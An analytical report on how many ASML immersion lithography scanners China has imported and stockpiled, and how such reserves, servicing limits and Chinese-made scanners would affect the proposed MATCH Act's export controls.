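Chinese-owned factories imported an estimated 343 of ASML's immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. The estimate, the fullest count of immersion scanners in China, comes from a report that the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, published on 26 September 2026. Nicholas Brown, a former export control official, and Saif Khan, a former technology adviser at the White House and the Commerce Department, wrote the report.

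| Model | Estimated imports |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | About 270 |
| More advanced models | 28 |
| Older models | About 45 |
| Total | 343 |

Press accounts disagree about which models the 28 advanced machines are. Lianhe Zaobao describes them as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners, while *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. The difference matters little for the controls, because all three models have needed a Dutch licence since September 2023. The total fits the House committee's data, which imply that China received roughly 20 to 25 advanced scanners in 2023.

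Brown and Khan estimate that China imported about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total, or about $73 million each. So more than half of the 343 scanners arrived in those two years. That leaves at most 164 at the end of 2023, which agrees with Hindustan Times' statement that the fleet has more than doubled since then.

The 343 scanners are an installed base, although headlines and Brown call them a stockpile. The count starts in 2012, and factories have been using many of the machines for years. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, estimates that about 350 are in operation. If that is right, hardly any of the 343 can be in storage, but the figure may be a rounded estimate of the whole fleet.

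The count also leaves out scanners in foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, and does not subtract machines that Chinese owners have retired or re-exported. It covers only ASML, so it excludes scanners from Japan's Nikon, the only other maker of widely used immersion machines.

It also does not show how Chinese firms responded to the MATCH Act. It ends in March 2026, just before the bill was introduced, and buyers had ordered the machines delivered by then much earlier. Some buyers may have expected a rule of this kind anyway, since the Dutch government had controlled exports of the NXT:1980i since September 2024 and could stop granting licences at any time.

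### A three-year supply for the memory makers

The Financial Times provided better evidence of a reserve in September 2026, when it reported that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough ASML machines for about three years of expansion. The three-year figure comes from a single source, according to Clubic's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML*, which describes the machines as accumulated in one place and ordered in another. The difference matters because the MATCH Act could stop ASML from delivering machines on order but could not take back those already delivered.

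The report does fit other evidence about CXMT, which bought several years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List. Lee Joo-wan, a chip analyst quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *After stock market whiplash, Korea's chip industry now faces growing China risk*, believes that Chinese memory makers stockpiled a huge amount of equipment because of American sanctions and began using it in 2025. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from about 3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. That increase is consistent with CXMT installing machines from storage, though new factories built without stockpiled equipment could have produced it too.

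These companies would need a lot of equipment for three years of expansion. CXMT has three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and its plans could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware. The brokerage Hana Securities projects that YMTC will grow from 180,000 wafers a month to 400,000 in 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If both expand this much, they would add capacity for about 520,000 wafers a month, or 6.2 million a year.

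A scanner that ran without stopping could make about 2.4 million passes a year, so each immersion pass on the additional wafers would need 2.6 scanners. If every wafer needed 20 such passes, the expansion would take 52 scanners running nonstop. Scanners stop for maintenance and adjustment, so the companies might need 70 to 100. The 20 passes are an assumption, and storage chips probably need fewer than DRAM.

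On these assumptions, CXMT and YMTC would have needed roughly 40% to 55% of the 179 scanners that China imported in 2024 and 2025, in addition to those they had already installed. That is possible but seems high, because SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's partner factories were also buying scanners. The figure is easier to believe if some of the reserve consists of dry scanners, which the CTS count excludes, or if the Financial Times' source was assuming a slower expansion.

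The two companies have good reason to keep ASML machines in reserve because, according to Clubic, they still prefer ASML's scanners to Chinese ones. They can also afford to leave machines idle, at least for now. CXMT made a profit of CNY 132 billion ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and 50 scanners at $73 million each would have cost less than a fifth of that.

### Why China's share of ASML's sales fell

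If Chinese chipmakers have all the scanners they need for several years, they should be buying fewer. China's share of ASML's sales has indeed fallen sharply since 2024.

| Period | Share of system sales | Share of total sales, including servicing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | – |
| First nine months of 2026 | – | 19% |
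| 2026, ASML's forecast | – | About 20% |

The system shares for 2025 and 2026 come from Lianhe Zaobao. Zhang gives the share of total sales for 2025 and the forecast for 2026, and Hindustan Times gives the nine-month figure.

But most of the expected fall in China's share of ASML's revenue in 2026 comes from growth in sales to other countries. In 2025, ASML's revenue was €32.7 billion, and China's 29% share was about €9.5 billion. For 2026, ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, and a 20% share would be about €8.9 billion. Sales to China would therefore fall by only about 6%. If ASML's total revenue had stayed at its 2025 level, €8.9 billion would still have been 27% of it.

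Scanner numbers show a similar pattern for 2025. China imported almost as many NXT:1980i machines as in 2024, while its share of system sales fell by eight percentage points. Buyers don't seem to have slowed down, at least for this model, though a growing reserve might have given them reason to.

Sales of machines may have fallen more in 2026 than the total suggests, because the total also includes servicing, which tends to grow as more machines are installed. Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reports that ASML's deliveries to China over four quarters were worth €7.2 billion. If this covers machines in the year to June 2026, it is about a fifth less than the €8.9 billion that China spent on them in 2024. A fall of that size would be consistent with the memory makers having cut their orders.

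Another possible reason is that ASML and other toolmakers had no spare capacity for China, as Roh Geun-chang, head of research at Hyundai Motor Securities, told Korea JoongAng Daily. ASML's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 55% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of investment in AI. In 2023 Chinese firms received more scanners because customers elsewhere postponed their deliveries, but in 2026 demand elsewhere may have left fewer for them. If so, some Chinese factories wanted more scanners than they got.

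The sales figures alone can't show which of these explanations is right. If the memory makers were using up a reserve, they would probably have turned down deliveries or given up their places in ASML's queue. If ASML was short of machines, it would probably have a backlog of unfilled Chinese orders, as it did in 2022, but it does not publish its orders by country.

CXMT's building plans give some support to the idea of a reserve. The company was due to install tools in a large new Shanghai factory in the second half of 2026, just after China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 14%, so some of the factory's scanners may have arrived earlier. There is also no sign that Chinese firms rushed to take deliveries in the second quarter after the MATCH Act was introduced, though ASML could hardly have supplied many extra machines so soon.

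### What a scanner needs after delivery

A sales ban does not affect scanners that a factory already owns, so the sponsors also want to restrict servicing. Servicing may be the more urgent concern for the memory makers. If they really have enough machines for three years, a ban on new sales would not limit their expansion before about 2029, but they would still need parts and repairs in the meantime.

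A scanner's light source wears out, and its lenses and positioning systems need regular adjustment. ASML supplies parts and software in addition to the six-monthly maintenance that Fedasiuk and Torres describe. Its support helps factories avoid stoppages and get better performance from older machines.

The scanners also generate data that even the factories can't see, according to @lithos_graphein. ASML uses this data to improve its designs. An independent repair company would therefore lack ASML's parts and some of its information.

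IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would begin to degrade after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source, and the time would vary between factories. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines would probably suffer earlier than a factory that prints 28-nanometre chips in fewer passes, because multi-patterning depends on very accurate overlay. If the estimate is roughly right and servicing ended between May and August 2027, yields would begin to fall between May 2028 and February 2029.

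Chipmakers could delay this further by stocking up on spare parts, which are much cheaper than scanners and easier to store. They have had since at least April 2026 to order these parts. They could also take compatible parts from some of their older scanners to keep newer ones running. Nobody has published figures for spare-parts stocks in China, so any estimate of a servicing ban's effect is uncertain.

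The hardest parts to replace are probably the light source and the projection lens. Clubic says these are also the main obstacles for Chinese companies trying to make their own scanners. Cymer, in California, makes many of ASML's light sources, which gives Washington a legal basis for applying American rules to the machines. Fedasiuk and Torres suggest applying the foreign direct product rule to American parts and software used in servicing if negotiations with the Dutch fail.

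### Repairs and upgrades without ASML

Chinese chipmakers have been learning to work on the scanners themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* cites a Financial Times report that SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers had spent about a year upgrading ASML scanners with grey-market parts and help from outside engineers. The chipmakers had also reverse-engineered some components. One aim was to improve overlay.

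James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, describes the use of outside engineers and grey-market parts as preparation for tighter limits on servicing. The effort also includes software. In December 2024, an American rule restricted programs that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese engineers have reportedly continued developing their own.

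The chipmakers' improvements to scanner overlay show that they have skilled engineers and access to some parts, but they did this work while ASML was still allowed to maintain many of the machines. Keeping more than 300 scanners running for years without ASML is harder than replacing selected components on a working one. The grey market also depends on parts from outside China and might not be able to supply all of these machines.

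SMIC has continued to make 7-nanometre chips since the earlier ban on servicing by American toolmakers, so losing that service did not shut its lines down. But scanners may be harder to maintain than the American tools, and SMIC may have kept some outside help that it would lose under the bill.

### The case for the bill

FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", IO+ reports. The sponsors also object that ASML and Tokyo Electron can service Chinese factories that American companies can't. American toolmakers lose that business, while China may still get the service, which helps explain why members of both parties support the same rules for American and foreign toolmakers.

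Brown and Khan argue for a ban on sales to all of China because controls on individual factories are hard to enforce. A factory that bought a scanner for older chips could later upgrade its production line, send the machine or its main parts to a restricted factory, or share the work on unfinished wafers with one. The Dutch government has not published its criteria for deciding which Chinese factories may receive an NXT:1980i, so outsiders can't check whether its approach prevents these workarounds.

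Brown's estimates also suggest that stopping new sales would matter despite the scanners already in China. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, he says that the existing fleet could support only about a tenth of American AI chip production through 2035, even if China used every scanner for AI chips and could make all the other tools it needed. If China kept importing about 90 scanners a year, it might approach parity with the United States within a decade, provided that American production leveled off and China gave AI chips a much higher priority than it does now. The estimate is a scenario, not a forecast, but the large difference between the two cases does not depend on the most extreme assumptions about China's priorities.

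The bill would also make the controls harder to reverse. BIS can loosen its own rules, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, but a president could not repeal a law without Congress. ChinaTalk notes that the government has not substantially tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, after tightening them every year from 2022. If the law fixed the limits, Chinese firms might have less reason to delay purchases in the hope of better terms from Washington.

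Amuse on X sees the loss of flexibility as a reason to reject the bill. It cites Trump's agreement in 2025 to suspend for a year the rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, as an example of what a president can use in negotiations. The sponsors could cite the same decision as a reason to limit the president's discretion, because it suggests that a president might trade the controls away.

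### ASML's objections

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but some people outside the company share the concern. Local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools grew from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein in Hindustan Times. Restrictions probably contributed, as did subsidies and the expansion of Chinese factories.

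John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China and co-sponsors the bill, thinks Beijing will replace ASML whatever Washington does. He told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually force the company out of the market. On this view, more years of sales would only give Chinese firms more machines to study and use. ASML's argument holds only if continued access to its machines reduces Chinese demand for local scanners enough to slow their development.

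@lithos_graphein argues that some continued sales help keep a Chinese rival out, because factories rarely risk an unproven scanner when they can buy one from ASML. On this view, a ban on servicing would leave ASML's fleet in China, worth more than $25 billion, to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company developing scanners. The company could hire ASML's local engineers, take machines apart and study the data that ASML now keeps to itself.

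This argument is stronger against a servicing ban than against a sales ban. Chinese engineers can already take apart a scanner that a factory owns, and some have reverse-engineered components. They would gain more if ASML's staff left the factories and took jobs with a local company. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the machine data would help them, because few people besides @lithos_graphein have publicly described its value. Even with good data, a company would have to make the lenses and light sources.

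The cost to ASML is also uncertain. IO+ reports that Dassen expected a full servicing ban to reduce revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. Based on the 2026 forecast, revenue would fall by €6.2 billion to €6.8 billion. But the usual estimate of ASML's Chinese service revenue is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure presumably includes machines that ASML could no longer sell to China. ASML might recover some of the loss by selling those machines elsewhere, since it expects to be short of capacity for at least two years.

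Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron could lose as well. They depend even more on China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, and all three use revenue from China to pay for research. A shortage of scanners could also limit the supply of older memory chips and of the 28-nanometre chips used in cars and consumer electronics. The effect on memory would be smaller at first, because the memory makers could still install the scanners they had stockpiled.

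### The Dutch government and Beijing

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands could not accept the MATCH Act coming into force, according to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*. The government says it prefers to decide each licence on its merits and coordinate controls with allies voluntarily. It coordinated its response with the European Commission, which was to examine how the EU could protect companies from the law.

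Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill from passing. Prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By then it might be too late to change the text, but the Dutch could still negotiate over how and when the administration applied it. The 150 days would be their deadline, though they could use that time to seek an extension.

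Dutch officials also complained that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies to restrict older chipmaking machines. The complaint has some merit, since an H200 provides computing power immediately. But unlike a chip, a scanner increases China's ability to make chips, so a government could reasonably restrict scanners while allowing chip sales.

Beijing objected to the Dutch controls of 2023 and has since given itself more ways to respond. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign company that breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions can face severe penalties, according to IO+. If ASML had to stop repairing scanners it had agreed to maintain, it could violate Chinese law by obeying American law. China could also restrict exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe.

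Brown thinks a gradual, long-term restriction would be less likely than a sudden one to provoke another dispute over rare earths. A Dutch minister, quoted in Aktiencheck's report of 3 December, *ASML Aktie* (2026), saw no sign in his talks that China planned to retaliate against the Netherlands. He said Beijing regarded the bill as an American matter.

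## How long a stockpile postpones a control

How long a reserve lasts depends on how much of the item a firm needs and how much it can still get after the cut-off:

coverage time = reserve ÷ (yearly need − yearly supply from elsewhere).

A stockpile lasts longer if the firm can also get parts from domestic producers, smugglers or foreign sellers outside the control's reach. Suppose a firm needs 100 parts a year and has 150 in storage. If it can buy 25 a year from a domestic supplier, the stockpile lasts two years. If it can buy 75, the stockpile lasts six years, and if it can buy all 100, it doesn't need one. A small increase in Chinese production therefore adds little time when production is low, but can add years when production nearly meets demand.

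### Memory stacks and scanners

Huawei's foreign HBM is the easiest reserve to put into the formula. The low estimate below assumes that China had 10 million stacks when sales stopped at the end of 2024, that Huawei got 70% of them, and that it needed enough to make the 805,000 Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025. The high estimate uses Epoch AI's figures: 13 million stacks, an 80% share for Huawei, 610,000 910Cs a year and about 1.5 million smuggled stacks a year.

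Nobody has counted China's idle scanners, so any figure for that reserve is a guess. Of the 179 NXT:1980i scanners China imported in 2024 and 2025, the low estimate is that 18 are in storage, and the high estimate is 100. A larger reserve also implies that factories need fewer scanners each year, because they did not install the ones in storage. They installed about 80 a year if 18 are in storage, but only about 40 if 100 are. The high estimate also relies on the generous assumption that 20 Chinese-made scanners a year fully replace ASML's.

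| | HBM, low | HBM, high | Scanners, low | Scanners, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 7.0 million | 10.4 million | 18 | 100 |
| Yearly need | 7.3 million | 6.1 million | 80 | 40 |
| Yearly supply from elsewhere | 0 | 1.5 million | 0 | 20 |
| Coverage time | 1 year | 2.3 years | Under 3 months | 5 years |

The two memory estimates are fairly close, but the range for scanners is too wide to be very useful, and only a count of uninstalled machines would narrow it.

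A chipmaker that runs out of spare scanners has to stop expanding, but not producing, because its installed scanners keep printing.

A firm can also make a stockpile last longer by using less of it in each product. Huawei did this with the Ascend 950PR, which seems not to need HBM at all. But if Huawei had doubled its output of 910Cs in 2025, its stockpiled HBM would have lasted half as long.

### When it pays to buy ahead

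Holding an item for a year costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses in that time. Buying ahead pays as long as

yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from lacking the item > yearly cost of holding it.

If a scanner costs €60 million, and interest and loss of value come to 10% a year, storing it costs €6 million a year. With a 30% chance of a cut-off each year, storing the scanner is worthwhile if lacking it would cost more than €20 million (€6 million ÷ 0.3), a third of its price.

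An AI accelerator loses value much faster. If a $12,000 chip costs 40% a year to hold, or $4,800, then stockpiling it is worthwhile only if lacking it would cost more than $16,000, which exceeds the chip's price. All these percentages are illustrative, but the difference between the two products does not depend on the exact figures.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Loss that justifies storing the scanner | Loss that justifies storing the accelerator |
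|---|---|---|
| 10% | €60 million | $48,000 |
| 30% | €20 million | $16,000 |
| 60% | €10 million | $8,000 |

A credible report of a coming rule raises the chance of a cut-off, so items that were not worth storing a month earlier may now be. For the accelerator, the loss from a cut-off that would justify storing it falls below the purchase price once the chance exceeds 40%. A chip already serving users earns money and costs nothing extra to hold. So when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for a year's supply of H20s by the end of May 2025, they either thought a ban was likely or expected to use most of the chips quickly.

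A factory that has every tool except a scanner can easily lose more than a third of the scanner's price, because it may be unable to use the other tools. An internet company that lacks an accelerator can use an older one or rent computing power abroad, so its loss is usually smaller.

The case for stockpiling is clearest for cheap components of expensive products. A TSMC die cost Huawei about $170. Even with a holding cost of 40% a year and a 30% chance of a cut-off, storing a die made sense if lacking it would cost Huawei more than about $230, which is less than 2% of the price of a 910C board.

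The rule leaves out the possibility that Washington will loosen a control. A buyer who expects a better chip to become legal next year has a reason to wait, as some Chinese companies apparently did before Trump allowed the H200. The rule also counts only the firm's own costs and benefits. If a shortage at one chipmaker would hurt its customers too, the Chinese government may want a larger reserve than the firm would pay for, and cheap state loans reduce the interest cost of holding it.

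### Reserves against an embargo

Economists studied a similar problem after the oil embargo of the 1970s, when the United States was considering a national reserve. *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) deals with the same trade-off between the cost of storage and the risk of going without, though the rule above treats it much more simply.

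Stored oil stays usable, whereas a stored accelerator becomes outdated. Oil embargoes also tend to end, so a country can plan to hold out until the sellers return. Chinese firms have less reason to expect chip controls to end, so a stockpile helps them most if it lasts until Chinese suppliers can replace foreign ones.

A reserve can be valuable even if nobody uses it. *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources* (Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi, 1984) models a buyer whose ability to withstand an embargo affects the terms it can negotiate. The model assumes that buyers cannot enforce long-term contracts across borders. Chinese chip buyers are in the same position under export controls, and could not make Nvidia deliver the chips they had ordered for 2024. The paper is about bargaining over the price of oil, however, while Beijing bargains with Washington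 over what Chinese companies may buy. A large reserve might let Beijing hold out longer for better terms, but there is no direct evidence that it has used one this way.

Sellers can benefit from stockpiling as well. Samsung, for example, found Chinese buyers for HBM that it had failed to sell for Western accelerators. *Stockpiling strategies and cartel prices* found that both producers and consumers gained in most of the cases it examined. With chip controls, though, a government imposes the restriction, not the sellers. Suppliers in its own country and allied countries profit from the purchases that weaken its policy, so they have little reason to discourage stockpiling.

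A country under threat of an embargo can also make the item itself. Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, considered a good that becomes cheaper to produce as domestic manufacturers gain experience. Producing some of it at home before any embargo can then make sense, even though imports are cheaper. Stockpiling can discourage this, because a chipmaker with ASML scanners in storage has less reason to let a Chinese supplier gain experience on its production line.

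### What 90 scanners could print

To know how much a reserve of machines weakens a control, one has to convert machines into chips. Fedasiuk and Torres estimated that the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. The calculation has three steps:

passes a year = wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × share of maximum output achieved,

wafers a year = passes a year ÷ passes per wafer,

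910Cs a year = wafers a year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2 × 0.8.

The last two numbers allow for the 910C's two dies and for losses in packaging.

Fedasiuk and Torres give the NXT:1980i's speed as 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Their maximum of 2.4 million passes a year corresponds to running nonstop at the lower speed. A 7-nanometre wafer takes roughly 92 to 116 passes in all, including the repeated passes on critical layers. Fewer of those passes require an immersion scanner if the factory prints the less demanding layers on dry scanners.

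SemiWiki quotes a CSIS estimate that about 16 of the 80 or so Ascend 910B-sized dies on a wafer, or 20%, work fully. Some of the others work at reduced performance, but Huawei's customers have shown little interest in them. Other industry estimates put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at about 40%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 275 | 330 |
| Share of maximum output achieved | 50% | 70% | 85% |
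| Immersion passes per wafer | 116 | 100 | 50 |
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Wafers a year from one scanner | 10,400 | 16,900 | 49,100 |
| 910Cs a year from one scanner | 66,000 | 108,000 | 630,000 |
| Wafers a year from 90 scanners | 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 4.4 million |
| 910Cs a year from 90 scanners | 6 million | 9.7 million | 57 million |

Only the high case produces "several million" wafers, mainly because it assumes few immersion passes. The middle case would still yield about twelve times as many accelerators as Huawei shipped in 2025.

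The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS) estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 910C equivalents a year in a factory with enough other equipment, according to World Journal. That is close to the middle case. If 90 scanners printed three million wafers, each would support about 210,000 910Cs at a 20% yield, about twice the CTS minimum. The two think tanks therefore broadly agree, although CTS may have used quite different assumptions.

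Of the technical assumptions, yield could change the result most. Raising it from 20% to the 80% that is usual elsewhere would quadruple output with the same number of scanners. The range for passes per wafer changes output by a factor of 2.3, and the difference in scanner speed is only 20%.

Which chips the scanners print matters even more. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies, which would take six scanners in the middle case and ten in the low case. Most of China's scanners print other chips, such as memory and 28-nanometre chips, so an estimate that assumes the whole fleet prints AI chips greatly overstates how many accelerators China will make.

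At the CTS figure of 100,000 910Cs per scanner, China's 298 NXT:1980i and more advanced scanners could support about 30 million a year. That is twenty times Huawei's expected shipments for 2026, and a little under 80% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year if the chips are about as powerful as Huawei's current mix. Brown's estimate that this would equal only a tenth of American production in the period to 2035 implies that American output grows to roughly eight times Nvidia's 2026 level. The existing scanners therefore limit Chinese output less in the next few years than his long-term estimate might suggest.

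### What would run short first

If six to ten scanners are enough for Huawei's 2026 target, something other than China's total supply of scanners must be limiting Huawei's output. DeepSeek's founder may still be right that China lacks advanced manufacturing capacity, because SMIC could have too few scanners in the factories that make advanced chips, or too few of the other tools those factories need.

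Multi-patterning puts a heavy load on deposition and etching tools. SMIC reached 7 nanometres with self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new China lithography*. The method uses the side-wall technique twice, turning each printed line into four. An estimate that counts only scanner passes leaves out this extra work.

CSIS's industry sources described deposition as a bottleneck for SMIC. Zafar writes in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that SMIC overcame an important obstacle to expanding 7-nanometre production by acquiring American deposition and other tools. Brown told ChinaTalk that shortages of etching and deposition equipment still constrain China. His estimate of what the scanners could do assumes that Chinese toolmakers will eventually solve this problem.

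HBM would run out even sooner. In the middle case, one scanner prints enough working dies in a year for about 135,000 910Cs before packaging losses, and these would need 1.1 million memory stacks. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026, which would be enough for a year's output from fewer than three scanners.

### Chinese-made scanners

Chinese-made immersion scanners would weaken a ban on ASML's sales more than any stockpile would. In July 2026 The Information reported that China planned to make five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

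The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with CNY 7 billion (about $1 billion) in registered capital. According to James, it took over engineers from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and from SMEE, the older state-backed scanner maker. The first machines are for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT to test, so they will add little or no chip output in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which relied on a single source, nevertheless described the machines as being in mass production.

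Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by late 2025, and SMIC hoped to use the design in production from 2027. The Financial Times compared the design with an ASML scanner from 2008. Yuliangsheng's machine can reportedly print 28-nanometre chips in single exposures and reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. Nobody has published its speed or overlay, so we can't tell how many ASML scanners 20 of these machines would replace. If each printed half as many good wafers as an ASML scanner, they would replace ten.

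The new scanners also depend on imports. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that many critical components come from Japan and that component delays limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. It also reports that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive resist for immersion printing. A foreign government could therefore restrict the components or the resist even after China had learned to assemble the scanners, and Chinese firms would then need reserves of those instead.

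Past announcements are another reason for caution. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre immersion scanner in 2023, but no factory has put it into use. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that local governments and companies exaggerate their progress because good news wins them recognition and money from Beijing. Aishengna may not be doing this, since it has not confirmed the reports about its machines, but wafers from a working production line would still be the best evidence that the machines work.

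### The 50% rule

The Chinese government is trying to create customers for domestic tools. Reuters reported in late 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese-made. Officials usually rejected applications that fell short. The government has not published the rule. It relaxes the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers do not yet make everything those lines need.

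Chinese equipment made up 35% of chipmakers' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. According to James, the share was above 40% for etching and deposition but only 18% for lithography, where the Chinese machines were mostly for older chips and packaging.

These shares affect how long a reserve of foreign tools lasts. If a factory can buy 40% of its etching tools from Chinese suppliers, a reserve equal to one year's total need lasts about 20 months instead of 12. If the share is 18%, the reserve lasts less than 15 months. With immersion scanner imports of about 90 a year, five Chinese machines would extend a one-year reserve by less than a month, even if they worked as well as ASML's.

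The rule does not force chipmakers to buy Chinese scanners. If scanners make up a quarter of a new factory's equipment budget, the owner can buy them all from ASML and still comply by spending two-thirds of the rest on Chinese equipment. State-linked organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but these were worth only about CNY 850 million (roughly $120 million). That is less than the price of two NXT:1980i scanners, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple machines.

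The rule has been more effective for other tools. One of Reuters' sources credited it with speeding up Naura's work on etching, and two said that SMIC was testing Naura's tools on a 7-nanometre line. Naura also developed replacements for worn parts in Chinese memory makers' Lam machines, which Lam could no longer service because of American restrictions. The rule can therefore also extend the life of foreign tools that Chinese factories already have.

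### How long until Chinese scanners are good enough

UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Counting from mid-2026, that would be between 2028 and 2031. The bank's analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers, but the comparison TNW reports from this work is about EUV scanners, so it is unclear how much the patents support the immersion forecast.

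AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* arrives at about 2035 for large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips. It bases this on ASML's history and the wider industry's:

| Starting point in China | Comparable period elsewhere | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's founding, 2002 | First DUV research tool to TSMC's 7-nanometre production, 30 years | 2032 |
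| SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | ASML's first DUV machine to TSMC's 7-nanometre production, 27 years | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's 2007 technology to the first NXT:1980, 8 years | 2033 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's 2007 technology to TSMC's 7-nanometre production, 11 years | 2036 |

This method relies largely on the experience of one company, ASML. ASML had to discover what worked, while Chinese engineers can take its scanners apart, buy foreign components and hire its former staff. They can also use AI to write software and run simulations, which AI Futures Project considers a large source of uncertainty. But China's makers of lenses and lasers have much less experience than ASML's suppliers had, and its chipmakers are less able to help a toolmaker find faults.

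The forecasts also cover different events. UBS predicts when China will make immersion scanners in volume, while AI Futures Project predicts when chipmakers will use them to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale. Chinese scanners might be good enough for 28-nanometre chips years before they can print anything finer. Even the less capable scanners would help advanced production, because a chipmaker could use them for its older chips and free its ASML scanners for 7-nanometre chips, if it could move the ASML scanners or convert the factory they are in.

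For 7-nanometre production, the early 2030s seem more likely than UBS's earliest date. Brown does not expect enough suitable Chinese scanners until the 2030s. Senior figures in China's chip industry suggested aiming only for trial operation of a fully domestic 7-nanometre line in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Dylan Patel is more optimistic about China's chances and predicted fully domestic DUV tools by 2030.

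If the MATCH Act ended ASML's sales to China in mid-2027, Chinese chipmakers would need enough spare scanners to last until domestic ones could meet their demand. The table shows how many spares they would need if no usable Chinese scanners arrived before the date given.

| When Chinese scanners meet the need | Spare scanners needed at 40 a year | Spare scanners needed at 80 a year |
|---|---|---|
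| Mid-2028 (UBS, earliest) | 40 | 80 |
| Mid-2031 (UBS, latest) | 160 | 320 |
| Mid-2035 (AI Futures Project, middle) | 320 | 640 |

If Chinese output grew steadily instead of arriving all at once, each figure would be about half as large. A reserve of 100 scanners, the high estimate above, might then last until 2031 at 40 a year. It would not last until 2035 at either rate. Under the 2035 forecast, Chinese chipmakers would therefore have to slow their expansion for several years, even if they had stored far more scanners than anyone has shown.

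## How governments can leave less time for buying

Governments have at least six ways to shorten a buying window or limit what buyers can get before it closes. The table shows roughly how much difference each could have made in the cases so far.

| Means | What it reduces | Size in an actual case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule effective on publication | The gap between announcement and effective date | 31 days for the October 2023 rules, as published |
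| Is-informed letter | That gap, and the time needed to write a rule | About four months from the first press reports to the December 2024 rule |
| Narrower allowances | Deliveries after the effective date | 122 days for Huawei's TSMC chips, 29 days for HBM |
| Same start date among allies | The time when one country still sells what another restricts | 11 to 23 months between the American equipment rules of October 2022 and the Dutch ones |
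| Country-wide limits | Purchases through companies not yet listed | Up to $3.3 billion of Lam's sales in its 2024 financial year |
| Cap on quantity | The amount bought during the window | 34 immersion scanners, if a cap had held China's 2024 purchases at the 2023 level |

In these cases, Chinese firms got most of their warning before any announcement, while officials were drafting rules or negotiating with allies. Making controls take effect as soon as they are announced does not remove those months of warning.

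### What American law allows

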